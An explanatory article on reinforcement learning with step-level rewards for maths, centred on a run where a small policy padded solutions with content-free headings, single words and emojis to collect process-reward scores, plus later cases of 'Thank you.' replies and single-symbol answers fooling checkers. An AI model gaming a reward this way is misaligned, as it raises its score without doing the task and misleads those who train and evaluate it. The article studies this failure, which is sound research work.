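# Single-word and emoji reasoning steps in language models trained with step-level rewards

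## How a language model is rewarded step by step

Researchers often train language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes text like the better-graded solutions more likely. The grade can depend on the final answer alone, or each step of the working can receive its own grade. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues rewarded a small model for each step that a second model scored well. The small model began writing long runs of very short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and solved fewer problems than it had before training. In 2025, another group combined the step scores differently, and its model came to reply "Thank you." or nothing at all. Both failures result from ordinary parts of the training set-up, starting with the definition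 of a step.

### Solutions and steps

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe this in reinforcement learning terms. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions. Because the draw is random, the same policy can produce different solutions to the same question, and each solution is called a sample.

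Take a problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? A policy might write:

> Step 1: 4 × 2 = 8, so Beth bakes 8 dozen cookies.
> Step 2: 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
> Step 3: 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The answer is 6.

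A reader can easily see three steps here, but a training program has only a string of characters and needs a rule for dividing it. In the solutions that Gao and colleagues print, each step begins with the word "Step". In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) first trained their model to put every step on its own line, so that line breaks could separate the steps. Other systems use a blank line or a special token, as Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

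The policy writes these markers itself, and the cutting rule treats the text between two of them as a step, whether it is one word or forty. The number and length of steps can therefore change during training, like the rest of the text.

### Three ways to score the cookies

Two more samples for Beth's problem help distinguish the scoring methods. Suppose the first takes a dozen to be ten, so it gets 8 dozen, then 80 cookies, then 80 ÷ 16 = 5. The second gets the right answer by accident, with only "Step 1: 4 + 2 = 6. The answer is 6."

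The simplest score is the success reward, also called a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. The check has to recognize the same answer written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a program that extracts the answer from the text, compares it with the known one as a string, and tries a more flexible comparison if the strings differ. Such checkers can make mistakes. The Skywork team examined five of them by hand and found that two accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones more often than the others.

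An outcome reward model is a language model adapted to predict the success reward without access to the correct answer. Given a question and a full or partial solution, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. To train one, researchers sample many solutions and label each by whether its final answer matches the known answer, without checking the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that a solution like "4 + 2 = 6" is therefore labelled correct whenever the answer is 6, even if the reasoning is wrong.

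A process reward model takes the question and the solution up to the end of some step, and outputs a step score for that step, often the probability that it is correct. Its training data need a label for every step, which can come from people or an automatic procedure. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) shows that process and outcome reward models differ little mechanically. The researchers copy one label across the whole solution to train an outcome reward model, and put a separate label on the last token of each step to train a process reward model.

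Here is how the three samples might fare. The last two columns hold invented figures.

| Solution | Success reward | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dozen; 96 cookies; 6 each | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 |
| 8 dozen; 80 cookies; 5 each | 0 | 0.10 | 0.97, 0.05, 0.60 |
| 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The 0.60 in the middle row is deliberately vague. The step divides 80 by 16 correctly to get 5, but 80 is the wrong number to divide. Lightman and colleagues chose to use labels only up to the first mistake in a solution, so their training data did not specify how to score the steps after it. According to Pan and colleagues, common process reward models may give later steps high scores even when an early one is wrong.

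The success reward column records the result of a check, while the other two columns contain predictions by a trained network, which can be wrong in ways that nobody has written down or can easily look up. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes process reward models in particular for making step rewards opaque and open to gaming, problems that checking answers had removed from outcome rewards.

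### From scores to a changed model

Training repeats one loop, often thousands of times. The program takes a batch of questions, the policy writes several solutions to each (eight, in the experiments of Gao and colleagues), and the scorer grades them. For each point in a solution, the program adds up the rewards from there to the end, and this total is called the return. The return excludes earlier rewards because what the policy writes from that point on cannot have affected them.

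If a question is easy, every solution to it may get the same high return, so the return alone gives the policy nothing to learn from. The program therefore subtracts a baseline from the return to get the advantage. The baseline is an estimate of the return the policy would get on that question anyway, commonly the average return of the other solutions to the same question.

Suppose the model writes four solutions, and their success rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. For each correct solution, the other three rewards average 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For each wrong solution, the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. If all four solutions were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would not change.

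The last part of the loop changes the model's weights, θ, according to

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | t)

where π is the policy, a is a token it wrote, t is the text before that token, and A is the advantage. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the weights so that this token becomes more probable after this text. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them back, by an amount that grows with the size of A. Gao and colleagues used a more elaborate version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to supply the baseline and limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy. The principle is the same. Nothing in the rule refers to mathematics, or to the reason a solution scored well. Whatever wording happened to sit in a better-than-expected solution becomes likelier, including wording that did no work.

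### The return with step scores

When a process reward model joins the success reward, the return for a whole solution becomes

R = α (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + w C − β log [ π(s | q) / π₀(s | q) ]

The question is q, and s is the sampled solution, which has n steps. The step score rₖ is the process reward model's output for the question and the first k steps. C is the success reward, which is either 1 or 0. The step scores are weighted by α and the success reward by w. Gao and colleagues write the formula with w equal to 1, but in their training runs they set α to 1 and w to 5, so a correct answer counted as much as five perfect steps. The policy is trained to raise the average of R over all questions and the solutions it samples.

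The final term is the KL penalty. π(s | q) is the probability that the current policy gives to the whole solution, and π₀(s | q) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. If training has made a solution ten times as probable, the logarithm of their ratio is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1, the value Gao and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which gives the penalty its name. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near text that the original model might plausibly have written. It doesn't depend on whether the text is correct, so it penalizes an unusual proof but may not penalize a fluent mistake. Lambert reports that many groups who train models on reasoning now switch the penalty off.

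With these weights, and ignoring the KL penalty, the sound solution to Beth's problem earns 0.97 + 0.96 + 0.97 + 5 = 7.90. The solution that treats a dozen as ten earns 1.62, and the accidental one earns 5.05. With the success reward alone, the sound and accidental solutions would have tied at 5. The step scores put the sound solution ahead, as intended.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) puts each step score on the final token of its step and the success reward on the final token of the reply. All other tokens get a reward of zero, but a token in the middle of a step still receives credit because its return includes all later rewards. Textbook reinforcement learning calculates the return by adding up rewards, sometimes shrinking the later ones by a discount factor, though work on language models usually leaves them at full size. A sum is one possible aggregation rule, or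 way of turning a list of step scores into a return, and taking the lowest score is another.

### Why researchers wanted step scores

A single reward at the end of a long solution does not show which steps earned it. In the four-sample example above, every token of a wrong solution gets the same −2/3, including the correct steps before the mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Enough samples will eventually solve it, since good openings appear more often in correct solutions, but long solutions require a lot of sampling. Lightman and colleagues describe the same problem in training a scorer. Most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling one more as wrong adds little information. Labeling each step shows where the first error occurs.

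Reward models were also attractive because they had worked well in a related task, choosing among finished solutions. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each test problem, ranked them with an outcome reward model, and kept the top one. This improved performance about as much as they would have expected from making the model 30 times larger. But in the first comparison with step-level scoring, in 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school problems.

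Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They ranked finished solutions by multiplying each solution's step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

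The same scores can also be used to train the policy. Lightman and colleagues called this a natural next step but deliberately did not try it, so their results are not direct evidence about it. The two uses also place different demands on a scorer. When it ranks finished solutions, the model that writes them stays fixed, but during training the policy keeps changing toward whatever the scores reward, and the scorer is soon grading text unlike anything in its own training data.

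A proxy reward is a measurable reward used in place of the success we want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising real success, or while lowering it. The success reward is also a proxy, as "4 + 2 = 6" shows, but a policy can earn it only by producing the right answer or by getting the checker to accept a wrong one. Step scores leave more room for reward hacking, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on them can exploit systematic flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better.

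A mild form of the problem had already appeared in 2021, without reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues found that their ranking method improved as they gave it more solutions to choose from, up to about 400 per problem, and then got worse. They explained that a wide enough search starts to find wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. Reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly. Lambert notes that it typically moves a policy much further from the original model than picking the best of several samples does.

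## The experiment in which steps shrank to single words and emojis

Lightman and colleagues had left reinforcement learning on step scores to future work. Gao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company OpenPsi, released their attempt on 19 October 2024. Others had already used reward models in training, and one earlier group's model got worse when trained on a reward model alone. Gao and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether adding a learned scorer further improves the policy when a program can already check the final answer.

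### The runs

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba with about 1.5 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues built an outcome reward model and a process reward model from the same starting model, so neither was larger than the policy. They trained the process reward model on automatically generated labels, with no human marking.

The researchers took training questions and final answers from the MathInstruct dataset but discarded its worked solutions, so the policy could learn only from its own samples. Each batch held 1,024 questions. A full run made five passes through the questions and took about eight hours on 32 H100 processors. The test problems came from the MATH dataset, and the researchers made sure that none of them appeared in the training set.

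The experiment used PPO with three different rewards. The first was the success reward alone. The second added the outcome reward model's score for the finished solution, and the third added the process reward model's score for every step. The experiment measured accuracy with both greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so each question gets one fixed solution. Sampling draws tokens at random, as during training.

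| Reward used in training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward and outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success reward and step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |

The outcome reward model made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that predicting correctness adds little when the program can check it directly. Training with the step scores cut the model's greedy accuracy by more than half within one epoch. The researchers report the first epoch because later ones were worse. The solutions also grew much longer and contained more steps, with no comparable change in the other two runs. The success-reward run, which serves as a control, used the same model and questions, so the step scores were probably the cause.

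The last row of the table is also odd because sampled accuracy is higher than greedy accuracy. Greedy accuracy is normally higher, as in the first three rows, because random draws introduce slips. After training on step scores, greedy accuracy dropped by almost 14 points but sampled accuracy dropped by only about two, so the policy could apparently still solve many problems when sampling led it away from its most likely wording. A related run, in which the researchers normalized the step scores before using them, ended the same way. Its greedy accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs but 12.36% after five, slightly below the sampled figure of 12.84%. These drops look more like the result of a worse default wording than a loss of mathematical ability, though two runs are thin evidence for that reading. Gao and colleagues also don't report how many of the wrong solutions failed to reach an answer.

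The evidence for the collapse itself has limits too. The paper gives one result for each reward, with no spread across repeated runs, and results can differ greatly between runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty answer checkers, describes an experiment on MATH in which the policy trained against a model that judged replies right or wrong. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Gao and colleagues also tried unmodified step scores on only this one small model. For their five other models, which have up to 7 billion parameters, they report runs with the success reward alone and runs with step scores altered by two remedies, called Clip and Delta. Their results therefore don't show whether a larger policy would have failed in the same way.

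### The printed solution

Gao and colleagues print one solution from the run with step scores. The question asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, .... The nth term is n² when n is odd and n² − 1 when n is even, so the tenth term is 10² − 1 = 99. The trained policy wrote the following.

| Step | Step score | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "Understand pattern." | 0.98 | It describes no pattern. |
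| 2: "Find known numbers." | 0.97 | The question has already listed them. |
| 3: "Establish formula." | 0.96 | There is no formula. |
| 4: "Plug numbers into formula." | 0.94 | There is still no formula, and no number. |
| 5: "Solve." | 0.93 | There is no answer. |
| (The figure leaves out many steps here.) | | |
| A single symbol | 0.20 | Nothing |
| "ready." | 0.12 | Nothing |
| "nothing." | 0.13 | Nothing |

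The first five lines name the stages of a solution in a sensible order. A student who followed them might well get the problem right, but none of them uses a number from the sequence. The late steps have lost their step numbers and colons and begin with only the word "Step", which is enough for the program to split the text there and request another score.

The return for the whole solution was 146.42. The largest score that the process reward model can give is 1, so this total puts a floor under the number of steps. With the weights from the training runs, a correct final answer would contribute 5, leaving at least 141.42 for the steps to supply. Even at a perfect score each, that takes 142 steps. If the answer was wrong, it takes 147. (A KL penalty would normally raise these figures, since the steps would have to make up for it.)

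The actual number of steps was probably well above the minimum, because the late steps earned so little. The eight printed scores add up to 5.23. If the answer was correct and the scores in the gap fell evenly from 0.93 to 0.20, the solution would have had about 250 steps. For comparison, a flawless five-step solution with the right answer earns 10.

Gao and colleagues report that single words and emojis appeared as the generation length increased. This could mean late in training, when solutions had become longer, or late within one long solution. The printed example supports the second reading, since it opens with headings and ends with stray words. Both may be true, but the researchers print nothing from different points in training that would settle the question.

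The headings also scored far higher, averaging 0.96 compared with 0.15 for the three late steps, so the policy needed more than six late steps to match the score of one heading. Step length doesn't explain the difference, because "Solve." is a single word and scored 0.93. The late steps lack numbering, come after more than a hundred other steps, and don't resemble anything in a normal solution. It's impossible to tell from one example which of these lowered their scores. The scores were still above zero, so each extra step added to the total.

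The example is weaker evidence for emojis than for empty steps in general. Machine-read text of the paper shows the symbol as "②", a circled digit rather than an emoji, although conversion could easily have turned a round emoji into one. The researchers say the model produced emojis, but they don't report how many solutions contained one, so emojis may have been common or limited to a few very long replies. The increase in the number of steps has better support, because Gao and colleagues tracked it throughout training.

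### What makes a step content-free

Gao and colleagues write of repeating "correct but unnecessary" steps in their abstract, but call the steps unnecessary or meaningless when they discuss the example. The printed lines don't repeat one another, and "Understand pattern." is neither correct nor incorrect. The wider term "content-free step" covers any step that adds nothing towards the answer, whether it is a word, an emoji, a stock phrase or a blank. A step is content-free if the solution loses no fact, calculation, choice of method or check when the step is deleted.

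Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction for whole replies in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They studied language models that compare a reply with a known answer and return yes or no. Some of these judges accepted replies that contained no answer. The researchers sorted these replies into two groups. "Non-word symbols" included a colon, a full stop and a single blank space. "Reasoning openers" were phrases such as "Thought process:", which introduce reasoning but contain none. The late symbol in the sequence example would belong in the first group, and the headings are close to the second.

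A short step can contain essential content. The step "10² − 1 = 99" has no words, but deleting it would remove the answer to the sequence problem. Scorers also don't necessarily penalize brevity. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) shortened the wording of solutions while keeping the mathematics, for example by trimming a sentence about a beanstalk whose height is 4 × 2ⁿ. The average reward fell by 0.01 with one process reward model and 0.04 with another. Both models are newer than the one Gao and colleagues trained.

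Plans are harder to classify. "Treat the odd and even places separately" contains no calculation, but it has content because it removes most of the difficulty from the sequence problem. "Establish formula." could appear unchanged in solutions to thousands of problems, and it doesn't help the reader solve this one. A step with a general heading can still be useful if the work follows. For example, Gao and colleagues include a solution by the original Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. The first step has the heading "50% of 220 cards" and then calculates 0.50 × 220 = 110. In the sequence example, the trained model wrote only the headings.

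Whether a plan has content can depend on the question. To make a judge harder to fool, Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 replies and labeled each one as a failed answer. One of these sentences states that the problem requires the mode, median and average of some donations. It clearly fails as a complete reply, but whether it is content-free as a step depends on the wording of the problem. If the question was to find those three figures, the step only repeats the request and is content-free. It has content if the question was different and working out that these figures were needed took some thought.

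A repeated line has content only the first time it appears, so whether a step is content-free depends partly on the text before it. Gao and colleagues made an example by hand for a later test of the scorer, copying the second step of the baseball card solution several times. Every copy was as true as the original, and a scorer that looked at each line in isolation could not detect the repetition. Redoing a calculation is different from copying it, since a second attempt at 220 − 110 might expose a mistake in the first. But when both attempts give the same result, a reader may not be able to tell a recalculation from a copy.

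In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mention that a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is stronger and specialized in mathematics, often produced strange characters when they sampled from it before their own training. It scored 52.76% on MATH with sampling and 83.30% with greedy decoding. By the deletion test, a step made up only of such characters would be content-free, but a sound calculation containing a stray character would not.

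But those characters are poor evidence of reward hacking. They did little harm under greedy decoding, when the program chose the most probable token each time, so they were probably unlikely tokens that random draws sometimes picked up. The empty steps, by contrast, hurt greedy accuracy most. Training on the success reward alone raised the specialized model's sampled accuracy to 79.95%, presumably because the characters became rarer. The characters' origin is unclear because the model had already been through reinforcement learning at Alibaba, where an outcome reward model supplied part of the reward. Calling a content-free step reward hacking requires evidence beyond its text that training made such steps more common because they raised the reward.

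### Odd text without step scores

Models trained only on final answers can also produce strange words, but the explanation for the empty steps does not apply to them, because an extra step adds no reward by itself. An odd word can still spread if it happens to occur in correct solutions. Training can also break down. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on problems with images that received one right-or-wrong reward for each reply. After a short period of exploration, it wrote strings of tokens that resembled no language, and its training accuracy collapsed.

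That breakdown came with a sharp rise in entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is very high, the policy picks tokens almost at random. Penalizing entropy prevented the immediate collapse. The policy in the experiment with step scores was more orderly, since its headings followed a standard plan and it kept writing the marker that triggered another score.

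Very short output is just as ambiguous. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, describes a model that was supposed to write code edits many lines long but ended up producing about four tokens. It also had a right-or-wrong reward, and it almost never succeeded, so nearly every attempt in a group earned zero and training had little signal to learn from. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 training steps, the reverse of what happened in the image experiment. Anyone who finds a one-word reply in a training log would need to check the reward before blaming a process reward model.

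### Later relatives

Emoji steps do not seem to have appeared again in later reports, but similar behavior has. The closest case is in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), where a policy trained against a small model that checked final answers learned to pass the check with a single character such as "{", or with long runs of meaningless text. Zhao and colleagues first noticed a similar problem when a training run collapsed into replies of fewer than 30 tokens, such as the one word "Solution". In both cases a judge accepted the whole reply as a correct answer, so adding a second symbol earned no more reward once the first had worked, whereas in the 2024 experiment every further step added reward.

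In a run reported in *ScalePRM* (2025), the number of steps also rose steadily during training, as did the reward. The average step score made up 40% of that reward, and a verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%. With a different reward, the same researchers saw solutions shrink to a single step. Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink, in one case to a single very long step and in another to no steps at all, as in the "Thank you." replies.

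Policies can also exploit step scores with text that looks like serious work. Roberts and co-authors at North Carolina State University found that a process reward model encouraged long, plausible chains of reasoning that ended in wrong answers. Tiwari and colleagues used two process reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on step scores alone, with problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. With one reward model, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, and its reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the other, which was trained to find the first wrong step, the policy came to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." As Tiwari and colleagues point out, that sentence contains no mathematical error. The reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps, and accuracy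 fell to zero.

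## Why a step that says nothing gets a positive score

The heading "Understand pattern." scored 0.98 out of 1 in Gao and colleagues' run. Another scorer gave "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." a 1. A scorer learns to predict the labels in its training data, and under the usual labeling rules a step that does nothing often gets a good label, so neither score is necessarily a malfunction.

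### Correct, or still on course

Step labels are either correctness labels, which record whether the step itself is right, or value labels, which record whether a right answer is still reachable after the step. Value labels are named after the value functions of reinforcement learning, which estimate future reward.

A true step doesn't always help a model reach the right answer, and a false one doesn't always prevent it. In Beth's cookie problem, "16 people make 8 pairs" is true, but it might lead a weak model to divide by 8 instead of 16. A model that continues from the false step "A dozen is ten" might notice the mistake and still reach the answer.

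Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, use "process reward model" only for a scorer that judges the current step, and call one that predicts future success a "value model". Lambert also notes that step labels need only show whether the step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path. In practice, researchers use "process reward model" for both kinds of scorer. Gao and colleagues say their process reward model estimates the correctness of individual steps, but they trained it on value labels.

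Some human labeling rules combine the two meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a rule that goes back to Uesato's 2022 comparison. The labeler looks for the first step that either contains incorrect reasoning or makes the correct solution impossible to reach unless someone revises that step, and all earlier steps count as correct. "Understand pattern." contains no incorrect reasoning and leaves the correct solution reachable, so it passes both tests.

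### Labels from eight attempts

Gao and colleagues took their labeling method from *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure that potential, a program cuts off a solution after the step and gives the question and the solution so far to a language model called the completer. The completer finishes the solution several times, and the program compares each final answer with the known one, without anyone examining the step itself.

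Shao and colleagues considered two ways to turn the results into a label. A soft label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise. They trained their scorer on hard labels from eight attempts, because yes-or-no labels work with standard software for training language models. Gao and colleagues used the same rule, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the completer.

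If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The hard label is therefore positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | Average soft label | Chance of a positive hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 |

Suppose a solution opens with "Understand pattern." This step neither makes progress nor introduces an error, so p stays about the same. If the completer solves this problem one time in five, the empty step counts as correct five times in six. An empty step later in a solution also leaves p about where it was, which is high after sound work and low after a fatal mistake.

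The step inherits only the chance of a positive label, because the program draws eight new attempts for each step. At p = 0.1, two neighboring steps with identical prospects get different labels about half the time. A scorer trained on many such labels learns their average, which is 0.57 here.

The choice of training questions improved these odds. Gao and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer each question 16 times, and kept the questions that drew both right and wrong answers. This removed every problem the model had never solved. On a question with one right answer in 16, an empty first step would have about a 40% chance of a positive label. With four in 16, the chance is 90%. (One in 16 may overstate the true success rate, because similar questions on which the model had no luck dropped out.)

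The completer, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was also much stronger than the policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. With sampling, the completer solved 48% of the MATH test problems and the policy solved 17%. The labels therefore reflected what the completer could do from a given point, even where the policy would probably have failed.

Hard labels can even give an empty step a higher score than a real attempt. For example, on a problem with p = 0.2, a step might state a formula that determines the outcome. The model always succeeds afterward if the formula is right and always fails if it is wrong. If the model finds the right formula one time in five, its attempts get an average hard label of 0.2, while an empty step averages 0.83. Soft labels would average 0.2 in both cases.

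The same effect occurs in less extreme cases. The curve 1 − (1 − p)⁸ rises steeply and then flattens, so a step that sometimes raises p and sometimes lowers it, with no net change, scores lower on average than one that leaves p unchanged. This follows from the scoring rule's arithmetic, and Gao and colleagues do not report measuring it.

Experimental evidence suggests that hard labels are positive too often. Shao and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand and found that 86% of the hard labels matched theirs when each step had four attempts. Accuracy fell as they added attempts, which they attributed to false positives. This fits the formula, since at p = 0.1 going from four attempts to eight raises the chance of a positive label from 0.34 to 0.57. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as attempts increased, but scorers trained on either kind performed about equally well. The researchers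 did not examine empty steps separately, so the share of false positives that were empty steps is unknown.

A value label can also depend on progress. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step by its success rate relative to the rate before it. An empty step does not change the rate, so its label depends on the threshold the researchers chose. The first step has no earlier rate to compare with, so it needs only a success rate of at least 0.5, which an empty step can meet on an easy problem. When the researchers checked 450 step labels by hand, they corrected 46.

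### Labels from people

Human labelers marked each step in PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in its context, and any calculation in it is easy to check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. A step that fails any of the conditions for neutral is negative.

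Many steps with no content are neutral under these rules. One solution in the dataset begins by repeating the question, which asks for the largest integer that divides two given numbers, and the labeler marked that step neutral. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring to subjects beyond mathematics, has a similar middle category called "OK" that includes restatements and encouragement such as "Good job!"

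A careful labeler would probably mark an emoji or a stray "nothing." negative, because neither is appropriate in the middle of a solution. The labelers' instructions also put gibberish and obvious repetition in the negative class. Headings and pleasantries can therefore avoid a negative label, but not all empty text can.

The neutral label records that a step made no progress, but converting the three labels into one score loses that information. Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral as positive and as negative when choosing among finished solutions, and settled on positive.

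| How the step scores combine | Neutral counts as positive | Neutral counts as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Lowest score | 77.6% | 77.8% |

The percentages show how often the chosen solution was correct. The conversion barely mattered for this task. Shao and colleagues also found little difference between training with two classes and with three, and they used two. But when a policy is trained on the scores, the conversion could determine whether a heading classified as neutral scores nearly 1 or nearly 0.

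Lightman and colleagues encountered empty steps without using reinforcement learning. In the first phase of data collection, the model proposed several next steps and people labeled them. The solution continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. For the second phase, the researchers had the model write whole solutions before people labeled them.

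Asking directly whether a step is useful does not give reliable labels either. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for systems that answer questions by searching for documents. A language model labeled the training steps, judging reasoning steps by whether they provided "new useful information". A frontier model then audited the labels. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but 0.12 for reasoning steps. The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

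The strongest evidence that scorers trained on human labels still reward empty steps comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose scorer, trained on the human-labeled dataset PRM800K, gave high scores to "Thank you." On PRMBench, a benchmark of fine-grained errors, it scored 70.2 for soundness and 75.8 for sensitivity, but only 52.2 for simplicity, the category that covers redundant and circular steps. A scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K got 52.1 for simplicity. These results show that scorers trained on human labels have trouble with empty or redundant text, but they don't establish that the labels are the cause, because each scorer's base model and training procedure could also contribute.

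### Automatic and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared the kinds of label more directly. They trained scorers on automatic labels, on labels from a language model that judged each step, and on PRM800K. They then tested each scorer in two ways. On ProcessBench, the scorer must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if it both finds errors and passes error-free solutions. In the other test, the scorer chooses the best of eight finished solutions.

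| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of the chosen solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-attempt method, data from Shao and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Eight-attempt method, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, and needed the least data. The newer automatic labels worked best for choosing solutions, but the differences were small, and a majority vote did better than any scorer, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing a solution like "4 + 2 = 6" counts as a success in the second test, so a scorer can do well on it without checking the steps.

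The scorer trained on the data from Shao and colleagues was especially lenient. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, it passed 95% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the faulty ones. The scorer trained on the newer automatic labels found 12% but passed only 54% of the sound solutions. *SCAN* (2025) also lists two main problems with automatic labels, their high rate of noise and the amount of computation they require. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the automatic labels and the judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of the data.

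Shao and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking on MATH, where their automatic labels beat PRM800K at choosing solutions. They attributed this to having four times as much data, and to a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and the LLaMA solutions they were scoring. The results are compatible because the advantage of human labels in the later comparison was in finding errors.

Neither comparison is much evidence of how a scorer treats empty steps. A scorer could find every first error in ProcessBench and still give "Understand pattern." the top score, since the heading is not an error. Cheng and colleagues' scorer reached an F1 of 57.5, one point above the best earlier figure they cite, but the policy they trained with rewards from that scorer alone still ended up writing "Thank you."

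### Scoring without the rest of the reply

Cheng and colleagues attribute the high score for "Thank you." to the scorer's causal attention mask. Most language models have this mask, which prevents the output at any token from depending on later tokens. The scorer therefore gives "Thank you." the same score whether it begins a polite reply that goes on to solve the problem or is the whole reply.

This explanation is not an experimental result, since Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the score would drop if the scorer could consider the end of the reply. They suggest that a scorer that writes out its judgment might do better, but leave that for future work.

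The limitation applies better to a single-step reply than to the sequence problem in Gao and colleagues' example. "Understand pattern." could introduce useful work. But when the scorer reached "Plug numbers into formula.", its input already showed that the previous step had given no formula. By "Solve.", the input contained four headings and no calculation. The scorer still gave that step 0.93, although it could have given a lower score without any information about later steps.

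Value labels explain these scores more easily. A capable completer can still solve the problem from the beginning after five empty headings. If the scorer's outputs matched its training labels exactly, a score of 0.98 would mean that about 39% of the completer's attempts succeed from that point, and 0.93 would mean about 28%. Such rates are plausible for Qwen2-7B-Instruct on a problem of this kind. The slow decline also suggests that each empty heading slightly lowered the completer's chance of success, or at least the scorer's estimate of it.

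### Unfamiliar words

A neural network produces a number for any input, even text unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues' scorer learned from solutions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote, which presumably contained few or no steps consisting of an emoji or the word "nothing." If so, no label determined what such a step should score, and the result could be almost anything. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that their scorer failed to catch long, repetitive replies because its training data contained none. Neither group tested this explanation by adding such examples and retraining the scorer.

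The three late steps scored close together and far below the headings. That would be a coincidence if their scores were arbitrary, so the printed scores offer little support for that explanation.

Value labels may also explain the low late scores. By the same conversion, these scores correspond to success in only 2% or 3% of attempts. A completer continuing a text after more than a hundred pointless steps might well write more of them and never reach an answer. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues do not report running the completer from that point.

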